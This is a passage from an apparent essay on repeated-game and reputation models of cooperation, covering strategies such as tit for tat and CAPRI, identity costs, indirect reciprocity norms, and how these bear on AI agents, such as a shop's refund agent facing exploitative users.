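Theorists have since grouped many well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and its opponent cannot earn more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Generous tit for tat is a partner as long as its forgiveness rate is below the deterrence limit. A rival strategy, such as unconditional defection or extortion, never earns less than its opponent.

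A player who meets a partner strategy therefore does best by cooperating fully. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can hold even if that player remembers more rounds than the partner does. This is useful for designers, who can't know how complex an exploiter's strategy will be.

A principal might prefer a policy that never loses to a user and still rewards cooperation. Tit for tat does both in an endless game without errors, but it breaks down with noise. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for strategies that are both partners and rivals, and found some. They singled out CAPRI, which is easy to interpret and is named for its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and in any other case defect. It accepts punishment after its own mistake, punishes the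 other player's, and then returns to cooperation. CAPRI did very well in their simulated populations under a wide range of conditions. So generosity in the strict sense, where a player accepts the larger share of any loss, is not the only way to sustain cooperation.

### Why generous populations are not safe

A robust strategy can still be replaced by chance, even though selection doesn't favour its replacement. Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among generous players, as they can among tit for tat players who never make mistakes, and defectors then exploit them. In an endless game with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors gain an advantage over tit for tat players once unconditional cooperators make up two thirds of the population. If the tit for tat players instead forgive 2/7 of defections, that threshold falls to 53%.

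Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy without random choices can be evolutionarily stable. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that every equilibrium can be upset indirectly if the range of strategies is unrestricted. Some newcomer does just as well as the existing players, spreads by luck, and makes it possible for another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. More sophisticated strategies are also vulnerable, so García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how players find new strategies than on how clever the players are. However, Boyd later showed, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that if every move may go wrong, a strategy can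 be stable provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history.

This instability usually produces a cycle. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modelled a finite population with three strategies. The population moved from unconditional defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection, but it could still spend almost all its time at tit for tat. However, García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a model with two cooperative strategies and only one uncooperative one is biased toward cooperation. When they included every deterministic strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, cooperation fell only modestly.

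A cycle can also start because lenient strategies do better than stricter ones. In the model of *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), conditional cooperators occasionally withhold cooperation from each other even when no defectors are left to punish. Unconditional cooperators don't lose payoff this way, so they become more common until defectors return.

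How often cooperation collapses seems to depend on the size and variety of the population. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated donation games in which cooperating cost as much as 95% of the benefit it gave. In populations of 1,000 under strong selection, the result varied with the share of players who switched to a random new strategy in each generation:

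| Share trying a new strategy | Where the population spent its time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | More in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.5% to 5% | Nearly all in cooperation |
| Above 5% | Nearly all in between |

Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators became too lenient. In large populations, a steady supply of new strategies kept the players varied, which slowed the shift to unconditional cooperation. In populations of 100, more new strategies shortened periods of cooperation. Cooperation was also much lower when Nowak drew new strategies evenly from the whole range instead of favouring extreme ones.

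Because so few separate policies are in use, AI agents probably resemble the small populations more than the large ones. A firm that has seen little fraud for a year may remove its checks to save money, which would begin the same cycle. But firms can restore an old policy as soon as losses rise, without waiting for a random mutation, so the uncooperative phase could be much shorter than in the models.

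### When exploiters never meet each other

Extortion fails in a single large population because extortioners meet one another more often as they spread. A shop's agent has less of this protection because it deals with users, and exploitative users rarely deal with each other. With the same payoffs as before, if the agent always cooperates, a user who extorts it earns 2.29 a round, one who always defects earns 3, and one who cooperates earns 2. These figures stay the same however many users exploit the agent, so the share of extortioners can rise past 20%.

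Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, hosts and the symbionts that live in them, and suggested buyers and sellers as another example. When both sides adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side gains because the faster side keeps adapting to it, and the best response to a fixed extortionate strategy is to cooperate.

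When AI agents deal with users, either side could be slower to adapt. If a firm leaves a policy unchanged for a year while users learn how to get the most from it, the firm is in the position of the hosts. If developers constantly retrain an agent on its results while users keep their habits, the users have the advantage.

This creates a problem for the drift argument. An agent that learns only from its own earnings is much like the learning partner in Press and Dyson's simulations, who became more cooperative under extortion. For example, a regular customer might demand a refund on every third order but still buy enough to keep the shop in profit. An agent trained on profit could learn to grant the refunds, because refusing would lose the customer. Exploitation pushes such an agent toward strictness when users bring in too little to be worth keeping. A firm might still choose to refuse profitable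 extortioners, to get better terms or to discourage imitators.

A partner strategy protects an agent whether or not exploiters meet each other. Against an agent that forgives 2/7 of defections, a user who always cooperates earns 2 a round, one who extorts earns 1.33 and one who always defects earns 0.86. This gives users looking for the best deal a reason to cooperate. The agent may be able to forgive more than Stewart and Plotkin's limit suggests. That limit is low because newcomers might exploit the existing players and also profit from cooperating with each other. Users who never deal with one another can't do that, so the relevant limit is closer to the deterrence condition, provided the agent recognises returning users and the relationship lasts long enough for them to care how the agent responds.

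## Models of repeat encounters, and users who come only once

Many users of a shop's agent never come back, and others come back under a new name, so they may not care how it would treat them next time. They have a reason to cooperate if another meeting is likely enough, and the likelihood needed depends on what they give up by cooperating and what they gain from it.

### How likely another meeting has to be

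A grim trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once, and then never cooperates again. No player can punish more harshly than this in the donation game. Suppose that after each round the two players meet again with probability δ, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Someone who always cooperates with a grim trigger player earns b − c in each of those rounds. Someone who defects gets b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

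(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

The deterrence condition gives the same threshold for strict tit for tat, so harsher punishment doesn't help. No other strategy can sustain cooperation below the threshold either. A player gives up c now to do a favour, and a favour in return comes a round later at the earliest, when it is worth at most δb. A partner who returned several favours for one would then need favours in return.

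The threshold of one third for b = 3 and c = 1 corresponds to an average of 1.5 rounds. If b is 1.25, δ has to be at least 0.8, which means an average of five rounds. So reciprocity doesn't require long relationships when the recipient gains much more from help than the giver gives up.

### What the folk theorem adds

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to repeated games in general. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. Roughly, if players are patient enough and see every move, they can sustain any division of the gains that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. A division is sustained when no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

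In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can always secure at least 0 by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which pays each player 2 a round, is therefore sustainable, but so are much less equal arrangements. If an agent helped every round and the user helped only half the time, the agent would average 0.5 a round and the user 2.5. The agent would still do better than by always defecting. Permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

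The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an experimental paper by Dal Bó and Fréchette, quotes Fudenberg and Maskin's own later complaint that the theory "does not make sharp predictions". The experiment supports the threshold as a minimum requirement. When the game was too short for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found cooperation more likely when it could be an equilibrium. If a principal meets the threshold, a generous policy can work, but users may still settle into a different pattern.

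### One agent and a stream of strangers

These results assume that both players expect to meet again. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses the case where one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. An AI service is often closer to this case. An opponent who plays only once chooses whatever gives the highest payoff in that round, so later punishment can't deter them.

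Cooperation's survival depends on the order of moves. The short-lived player always cheats if it moves second or if both sides move at the same time. The long-lived player then has no reason to cooperate and cheats too. But if the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player can respond within the same encounter, and both may cooperate.

An agent that moves second can be quite generous to people it will never see again. Suppose that a customer pays before a shop's agent delivers, with b = 3 and c = 1 for both sides. If the agent delivers only to customers who pay, a customer earns 2 by paying and 0 by not paying. If it also delivers to a fraction q of those who don't pay, not paying earns 3q, so paying is at least as good when q is at most two thirds. This is the deterrence condition with δ = 1, because the agent's response is certain to reach the customer.

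The agent also has to be trustworthy, since it could take the payment and deliver nothing. That would save it c once, but it would lose b − c on each later customer who heard about it and stayed away. Delivering is worthwhile if the chance that another customer follows is at least c/b. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to the firm's future with all its customers rather than with any one of them. Most firms meet it easily if customers can find out how the agent has behaved.

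Being known as fair helps the principal by bringing in customers who would otherwise not risk paying first. It doesn't make a one-time user honest if the agent has to move first. A customer who asks for a refund on a parcel that did arrive already has the goods, and a driver whom a self-driving car lets in from a side road is gone before the car could respond. The shop can sometimes change who moves first, for example by asking for the item back before it pays the refund, but the car can't.

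A principal might instead check some refund claims at random, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that a random policy can lose its benefit when opponents cannot see the probabilities behind it. In one of their examples, the long-lived player earns 4 from one action and 2 from another, as long as opponents respond favourably. They do so only if she takes the less profitable action at least half the time. If opponents can see the probabilities she uses, she can earn 3 on average. If they see only what she did, she can average at most 2, because she is always tempted to take the more profitable action and they have to punish her when she does. Similarly, a shop that says it checks half of all claims will be tempted to check fewer. An AI agent may have an advantage because an outside auditor could inspect the software that decides which claims to check.

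### Punishment by strangers

Cooperation among people who rarely meet the same partner twice might also survive if third parties punish defectors. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can work even when people know nothing beyond their own experience. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners. A single defection then spreads through the group until it harms the person who started it.

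Punishment spreads quickly. Each defector turns a new partner into a defector, so the number of defectors roughly doubles every round at first. Defection therefore takes only about twice as many rounds to spread through a million people as through a thousand. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that a cooperative equilibrium sustained by this threat doesn't require excessive patience and can survive small amounts of noise. His strategies limit the damage by occasionally restarting cooperation, for instance when everyone sees the same random signal.

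But the noise has to be very small compared with the size of the population. If 1,000 people each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, about ten of them will defect by accident in every round, and cooperation will never have time to recover. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a more damaging problem, which Wolitzky identified with Takuo Sugaya. Suppose each person has a small chance of being a committed defector, who never cooperates. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall almost to the level of mutual defection, however patient everybody else is, because an ordinary player who always defects looks like one more committed defector and hardly changes anyone else's behaviour. Recognising partners solves this, but only if any two people meet often enough to punish each other directly.

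This is relevant to the drift argument because a firm that tightens its policy for everyone after losing money to a few users is also punishing collectively. One exploiter among 100,000 users barely affects the firm's losses, and so barely affects how the agent will treat that exploiter later. Wolitzky reports that in large groups with noisy information, collective punishments give individuals a reason to cooperate only if they are extremely patient. A stricter policy can still save the firm money, but the prospect of it will deter hardly anyone, so the firm gains less than it would from a policy that responds to each user's own conduct.

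Copies of an AI agent have an advantage over the strangers in Kandori's model because they can all consult one customer database. If a user cheats one copy, every other copy can respond to that user without punishing honest users. This only works if the database identifies the user correctly.

### What free identities cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can change their identities freely. In their model, a large population plays a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with new random partners each round and a public record of what every identity has done. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. If identities are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change identities freely, a cheat can return under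 a new name. No punishment can then leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer, so players have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive.

Friedman and Resnick call the resulting convention "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If players stay for ten rounds on average and mistakes are very rare, established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. This costs the average player about 5% of what full cooperation would earn over a lifetime. If players stay for only five rounds on average, the loss is about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large populations with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better.

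Friedman and Resnick mention similar customs in real communities. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once, and card traders expected the person without a reputation to post their cards first. A shop's agent might give new customers lower refund limits or ask them for a deposit. In the model, arrangements that transfer something from newcomers to others are more efficient than ones that waste it, so a fee is more efficient than a long registration form.

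A fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may also keep out honest users who are poorer. A refundable deposit is easier on people who plan to stay only briefly, but somebody has to decide who forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a disadvantage on an internet where people distrusted central authorities. A shop already makes such decisions about its customers, though they may not trust it to be fair.

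### Putting recognition into the deterrence condition

An agent can only respond to a returning user's past behaviour if it recognises the user. Let ρ be the probability that it does. If it treats unrecognised users as newcomers and cooperates with them, then cheating affects the next meeting only when there is one and the agent recognises the user. The chance of both is δρ, so the deterrence condition from the models of noise becomes

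δρ(1 − q)b ≥ c.

Suppose that users return with probability 0.8 but the agent recognises them only 30% of the time. Then δρ is 0.24. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is below the threshold of one third, so exploitation pays even if the agent never forgives anyone it recognises. At least 42% recognition would be needed to deter exploitation at all:

| Recognition probability ρ | Highest forgiveness rate that still deters (δ = 0.8) |
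|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | none |

A permanent ban doesn't change the threshold. In the example, a user who always cooperates gets 2 a visit over an average of five visits, or 10 in total. A user who cheats every time gets 3 on the first visit and 3 on the 70% of later visits where the agent fails to enforce the ban. With an average of four later visits, the total is 11.4. Better recognition or a larger benefit from cooperating would deter this user, but a longer punishment would not.

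The formula also treats recognition as random, but users can often choose whether to be recognised. Honest customers log in to keep their order history and loyalty points, while exploiters open new accounts. A shop may recognise 90% of returning customers but hardly any of those who cheated it, and only the recognition rate for cheaters matters for deterrence.

If new identities are free, an agent that trusts strangers in effect forgives every cheat who returns under a new identity. The limit on forgiveness then applies to strangers as well. At δ = 0.8, the agent can cooperate with newcomers at most 58% of the time if it wants established users to stay honest, even if its own record-keeping is perfect. Making identities costly to replace relaxes this limit. Cheating saves a user 1 unit now, and with probability 0.8 the user will later need a new identity. If a new identity costs at least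 1.25 units, the agent can trust every newcomer fully. So instead of being strict with everyone, a principal with this problem can stay generous to customers with a record and be careful only with strangers, or it can raise the cost of a new identity.

### Accounts, memory and payment details

Existing services differ widely in how hard it is for a user to start again under a new identity. An account that needs only an email address gives almost no protection. Friedman and Resnick noticed this at eBay, where users who changed their name through the official procedure kept their feedback, but those who registered again with a new email address did not. A phone number is harder to replace. Payment details are probably the best identifier most shops have, since few people have many bank cards and shops need somewhere to send refunds. Delivery addresses help for the same reason, although people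 who share a home may be mistaken for one another.

Persistent memory, which lets an AI assistant carry information from one conversation to the next, helps only partly with recognition. The assistant usually stores memories by account, so they make its response to a known user more accurate but don't connect that user to a second account. Exploiters who can delete the memory or switch it off will do so whenever it counts against them.

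The condition therefore holds best for AI agents whose users have something to lose with their account, such as a paid subscription, a business contract or years of purchase history. It holds poorly for a free chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. A self-driving car's passengers have accounts, but other drivers and pedestrians don't. A fleet could in principle recognise number plates, but it probably has little chance of meeting a particular driver again in a situation where it could withhold a favour.

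### Credentials that show a user is a distinct person

One way to make identities hard to replace is to issue each person only one. Requiring everyone to use their legal name would do this, but it would also remove anonymity. Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity, and that it also benefits whistle-blowers, dissidents and people who want to keep their purchases private. This serious objection applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because users may tell them about illness, debt or trouble at work.

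An agent doesn't need to know who a user is, only that the user isn't someone it has already met under another name. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who has long worked on strengthening anonymity, makes this distinction in *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015). He was writing about Facebook's rule that people must use their authentic names, which civil liberties groups opposed. Ford agreed with Facebook that people often abuse anonymity, but wanted platforms to verify that an account belongs to a real person without verifying the person's name. Since then, deepfakes and easily generated AI text have added to the pressure for accountability online, including proposals that governments limit anonymity for the most influential social media accounts.

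Friedman and Resnick had already worked out how such a credential could function. They call it a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and each person can have one for each community:

1. The user creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, disguises the public one mathematically and sends it to an issuer, signing the request with their real identity.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not already had a credential for the community, and signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
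3. The user removes the disguise. The issuer's signature remains valid, and the user can now show it to others.

The issuer knows that the person has a credential but not which one. It could still guess which by watching for a new credential to appear soon after a request, so users should wait a random time before using theirs. In the model, these identifiers restore nearly full cooperation, because anyone who declines to use one signals that they may want to disappear. Newcomers who do use one no longer have to accept poor treatment at first.

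This answers much of the privacy objection. The issuer still has to establish who is a distinct person, which requires documents, biometrics or something similar, and people without them may be shut out. If many firms accept the same credential, they can combine their records of the holder's activity, so privacy depends on using a separate identifier for each service. People can also sell or lend credentials. And if an agent wrongly records someone as a cheat, that person can't escape the record by starting again, so a service that adopts such credentials has more reason to let old offences lapse.

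## Models of reputation and indirect reciprocity

In game theory, indirect reciprocity means helping or refusing someone according to how that person has treated others. It can deter exploitation even when the same parties rarely meet again. For example, a user who will never meet the same agent again may still behave well if other agents will find out how the user treated it. But indirect reciprocity requires information about people's past conduct and a rule for judging it, and some plausible rules don't work.

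### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, proposed a simple model in which every player starts with a score of 0. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient, and the donor decides whether to give up c so that the recipient gains b. Helping raises the donor's score by one, refusing lowers it by one, and the recipient's score stays the same. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Players with a very low k therefore help everybody, and players with a very high k help nobody. Players with k = 0 help anyone who has helped at least as often as refused, including newcomers.

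In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, so the same two players almost never met twice. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the strategy k = 0 had displaced all others after 166 generations. Even two interactions per lifetime were enough for cooperation to win, although others can punish a defector only if it acts as a donor first and a recipient later. With two interactions, that happens a quarter of the time.

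When a few offspring adopted random strategies, the population cycled endlessly from discriminating players to unconditional helpers to defectors, much as it does under direct reciprocity. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, presumably because they arrived while enough discriminating players remained to stop them.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how much players need to know about each other. Suppose that everyone gives once and receives once per round, and that donors help unless they know that the recipient is a defector. Let r be the chance that they know the recipient's reputation. Someone who always helps earns b − c a round. A defector pays nothing and receives help only from donors who don't know, which is worth (1 − r)b. Helping therefore pays better if

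b − c > (1 − r)b, which simplifies to r > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors have to know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. If they forgive known defectors with probability q, helping does at least as well as defecting when r(1 − q)b ≥ c. This has the same form as the deterrence condition, with r in place of the chance of meeting the same partner again.

The threshold may depend on the model's all-or-nothing choices. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets reputations and the amount of help take any value. In that model, missing information mainly affects how the population settles and does not change the overall conclusion about stability.

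### Justified and unjustified refusal

Image scoring has a flaw, because a player who refuses to help a defector also loses a point. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, that everyone plays k = 0, and that Dan's score is −1 because he refused to help somebody. Ann, whose score is 0, meets Dan as a potential donor. If she refuses, she saves 1 but her score falls to −1, so Ben, who meets her next, refuses to help her and she misses out on 3. Ben's own score then falls, so somebody else may refuse him. If Ann helps Dan, she gives up 1 and later gets 3 from Ben. She therefore does better by helping Dan, and if everyone in her position does the same, nobody punishes him.

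The economist Robert Sugden had described a rule in 1986 that avoids this problem. Players start in good standing and lose it only by refusing someone in good standing. Dan is in bad standing, so Ann's refusal is justified and she stays in good standing. Ben then helps her, and she ends up with 3 instead of 2. Dan misses out on help worth 3, and nobody else suffers. He can recover his standing by helping Ann or Ben.

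In 2004, the theoretical biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for every norm of this general kind that keeps cooperation stable. In their framework, a reputation is either good or bad, and the verdict on a donor may depend on the donor's action and on both players' reputations. That leaves eight situations to judge and four in which a donor must decide whether to help, which makes 4,096 possible norms. They found eight successful ones, now known as the leading eight. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, a doctoral thesis, sets them out in full. All eight count helping a good person as good and refusing a good person as bad, and all allow a good player to refuse a bad one without losing reputation. They differ only in the other three situations. The table compares image scoring with three of the eight:

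| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Consistent standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Is good and refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | good |
| Is good and helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Is bad and helps a bad recipient | good | good | good | bad |
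| Is bad and refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | bad | good |

Under consistent standing and stern judging, Ann would lose her good name by helping Dan, so she has a further reason to refuse.

Theorists now understand these norms well for the case where everyone shares the same opinion of each player. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives the conditions that every stable norm must meet in that case. These conditions reproduce the leading eight and also cover norms with costly punishment and several kinds of error.

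### When observers judge for themselves

People usually form their own opinions, and they don't all see the same things, so one misperception can divide a population even when everyone follows the same norm. Suppose everyone is in good standing, but Ben has misread something Carol did and thinks she is bad. He refuses to help her and believes he is justified. The others still think Carol is good, so they now judge Ben to be bad and refuse to help him. Ben considers their refusals unjustified and lowers his opinion of them.

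Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested how the leading eight cope with this. In their main simulations, players observed 90% of other people's interactions and misperceived 5% of what they saw. First they fixed a population in which a third of the players followed one of the norms, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Then they let the same three strategies compete, with b five times as large as c. Schmid's thesis gives these results:

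| Norm | Followers judge each other good | Followers judge defectors good | Share of time the norm prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern judging, which does very well with public reputations, did no better than tossing a coin. Followers of the judging norm came to think that everyone was bad, so they never helped anyone and did exactly as well as defectors. Simple standing failed because it gives defectors a good reputation for refusing other defectors, and they have more chances to do so as defectors become more common. Once defectors had taken over, the norm could hardly ever spread again.

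Only consistent standing competed successfully against both rivals. Even then, the population's average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%, because new errors accumulated before the players had resolved earlier disagreements.

Other simulations are somewhat more hopeful. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) also found cooperation unstable when people judge privately, but discriminating players could coexist stably with unconditional cooperators. Hilbe and colleagues saw similar mixtures when players tried new strategies more often, but defectors still occasionally invaded under two of the three norms.

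### Remedies for disagreement

The most direct remedy is to have one observer judge each act and tell everyone the verdict. The observer will sometimes be wrong, but everyone will share the same wrong opinion, and the misjudged player can correct it by helping someone good. A public rating system works roughly like this. It also needs a rule for people without ratings, so *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) adds "unknown" as a separate reputation that the norm has to cover.

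Gossip can bring players to agree on each other's reputations without a central authority, as long as most of it is honest. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) let players mislead each other about third parties. The players stopped agreeing on reputations, and cooperation collapsed.

Under generous assessment, observers sometimes judge a bad act as good. Schmid found that this does not keep the leading eight from failing when opinions are private, even though forgiveness works well between two players. A likely reason is that private forgiveness adds disagreements. If two observers see the same bad act and each independently forgives it with probability 0.3, they will disagree about the person 42% of the time.

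Graded reputations do better when information is imperfect. In Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, players score each other on a scale and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. One misperceived act therefore seldom changes how a player treats someone with a long good record. In an earlier version of this work, Schmid's thesis, Schmid found high cooperation under four of the leading eight norms, even with considerable noise. Schmid concludes that a norm also needs to make it hard for bad players to regain a good reputation, which simple standing fails to do.

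Another approach ignores context altogether. The thesis describes a simple rule of this kind, called generous scoring, which came out of *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021). Players always think well of someone who has just helped, and with a fixed probability they also think well of someone who has just refused. This is generous tit for tat applied to how people treat others. If everybody follows it, no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, however sophisticated.

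This seems to contradict the case against image scoring, and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* still describes rules that ignore context as insufficient. The difference is how often observers forgive refusals. If b = 3, c = 1, information is reliable and observers forgive two thirds of refusals, Ann saves 1 by refusing Dan and later loses 3 with probability one third, so on average she breaks even. If observers forgave less, she would do better by helping everyone, including defectors. If they forgave more, she would do better by helping nobody. Generous scoring works at the point where punishing a defector brings neither a loss nor a gain. This makes it an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because selection does not stop other strategies from spreading by chance.

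### Responding to how the last stranger behaved

People may also treat the next person they meet according to how the last one treated them. Theorists call this generalized reciprocity, or paying it forward. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, compared it with the other two forms in one model. Random pairs of players meet, and the rest of the population watches, with a chance ε of misperceiving what each player did. Pal and colleagues derived the highest forgiveness rate that can sustain full cooperation under each form of reciprocity. For 50 players with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, their formulas give:

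| Chance of meeting the same partner again (δ) | Direct | Indirect | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.57 | none |

The direct column repeats the limits from the deterrence condition. The indirect limit hardly changes as repeat meetings become rarer, because a defector will soon meet somebody else who was watching. In a very large population, the indirect limit is 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b), which depends on how accurately observers see but not on δ. With these payoffs, no forgiveness is possible once observers misperceive a third of what they see.

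Generalized reciprocity allows almost no generosity. A defector harms one stranger, who then refuses to help another, and many more refusals may follow before one reaches the defector. If the people in between often forgive, the chain ends too soon to deter anyone. With 10,000 players and δ = 0.9, the limit on forgiveness falls to about 0.02%.

The evolutionary simulations are consistent with this. When players could use only generalized reciprocity, almost any newcomer could replace a population that forgave half of all defections, and defection prevailed in both short and long games. Under indirect reciprocity, cooperation evolved even in short games, and generous strategies often replaced less forgiving ones. Under direct reciprocity, cooperation needed long games to evolve, but in those games direct reciprocity did best.

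When players could choose among all three forms of reciprocity, generalized reciprocity often undermined the other two. Players who respond to help by helping someone else do just as well as direct reciprocators while everyone cooperates, so they can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them, and cooperation rarely recovers. Earlier simulations without generalized reciprocity had found much more cooperation. Players who frequently tried new strategies avoided this collapse, and most cooperated through direct reciprocity.

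Pal and colleagues found that players avoid generalized reciprocity when direct reciprocity is also available, whereas in an earlier model by Nowak and Roch, direct reciprocity helps generalized reciprocity to spread. Pal and colleagues attribute the conflict to different definitions of direct reciprocity, which in the earlier model only rewards help already received. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, found that generalized reciprocity cannot evolve in a population that mixes at random, but can if similar players tend to meet each other. Experiments show that people do pay help forward, and Pal and colleagues suggest that the habit may have arisen for reasons other than material gain, such as empathy.

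An AI agent practises generalized reciprocity if its treatment of each user depends on how recent users in general behaved. This can happen when a developer retrains an agent on its past dealings with users, many of whom cheated, which is one version of the drift argument. Like other collective punishments, generalized reciprocity deters hardly anyone. It may also be hard to abandon, since selection strongly favoured it in Pal and colleagues' simulations once defection was common. A developer can move the agent away from it by providing information about the particular user, which direct and indirect reciprocity require.

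### A record of users that all copies share

If copies of an AI agent share a customer database, they also avoid the problem of private opinions. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds artificial agents to a model population with private opinions. It assumes that these agents all agree about everyone, because they communicate, use a common database or run as a single system. In the model, after fairly few interactions with such an agent, the other players also recognise justified refusals more widely.

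A shared record could deter exploitation even by users who never visit the same shop twice. Without one, even agents that forgave nothing would not deter these users. Suppose such a user is certain to deal with another participating shop, whose agent finds the user's record half the time, so r = 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, r(1 − q)b is at least c if agents forgive no more than a third of known offences.

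The disadvantage is that mistakes spread as well. Pires and Santos assume that when one artificial agent recalls a reputation wrongly, they all do. For example, if 100 shops have agents that each wrongly list 5% of honest customers as cheats, and the agents judge independently, about five shops will refuse an honest customer who tries them all. If the shops share one list with the same error rate, the average number of wrongful refusals is the same, but they all fall on the 5% of honest customers who can't shop anywhere.

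These people may also be unable to regain a good reputation. All of the leading eight let a player with a bad reputation recover by helping someone in good standing, but a customer whom every agent turns away never gets that opportunity. Agents that share a record could preserve the opportunity by still selling to listed customers who pay in advance, and restoring their standing after a few honest transactions. A graded score would also help, since one mistaken entry would then not be enough for a refusal.

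Whoever keeps the record may have reasons to distort it. A shop could list customers who complain too much, and other shops would then punish those customers for something that harmed nobody. The result on deceptive gossip suggests that such abuse could make the record useless to everyone. A developer whose model serves many shops has the technical means to combine their records, but the shops may not want competitors to learn from their customer data.

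The law also limits what firms can do. The European Union's data protection rules require a lawful basis for keeping personal records, and they let people see and correct their data and contest some fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, which might cover a landlord's agent that consults a record of refund disputes. A right of appeal weakens deterrence, because exploiters will appeal too. But the models suggest that it is still valuable, since accurate records allow agents to be more forgiving.

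In the models, everyone is sometimes a donor and sometimes a recipient, and everyone has a reputation. Most online ratings, however, apply only to providers. Customers review shops, but a shop's agent usually can't see what other shops think of a customer, so r is close to zero for users. Some platforms, such as ride-hailing services, let providers rate customers too, but providers can use these ratings to retaliate. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, partly because sellers had used it against buyers who complained.

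One-sided ratings also recreate the flaw in image scoring. An agent that refuses a dishonest refund claim may get an angry public review, and readers can't tell whether the refusal was justified. The shop often can't explain without revealing private details about the customer. This may hurt AI agents more than human staff. Pires and Santos cite experiments in which people judged other people mainly by their intentions but judged artificial agents mainly by their actions. If so, an AI agent will get little credit for having a good reason to refuse.

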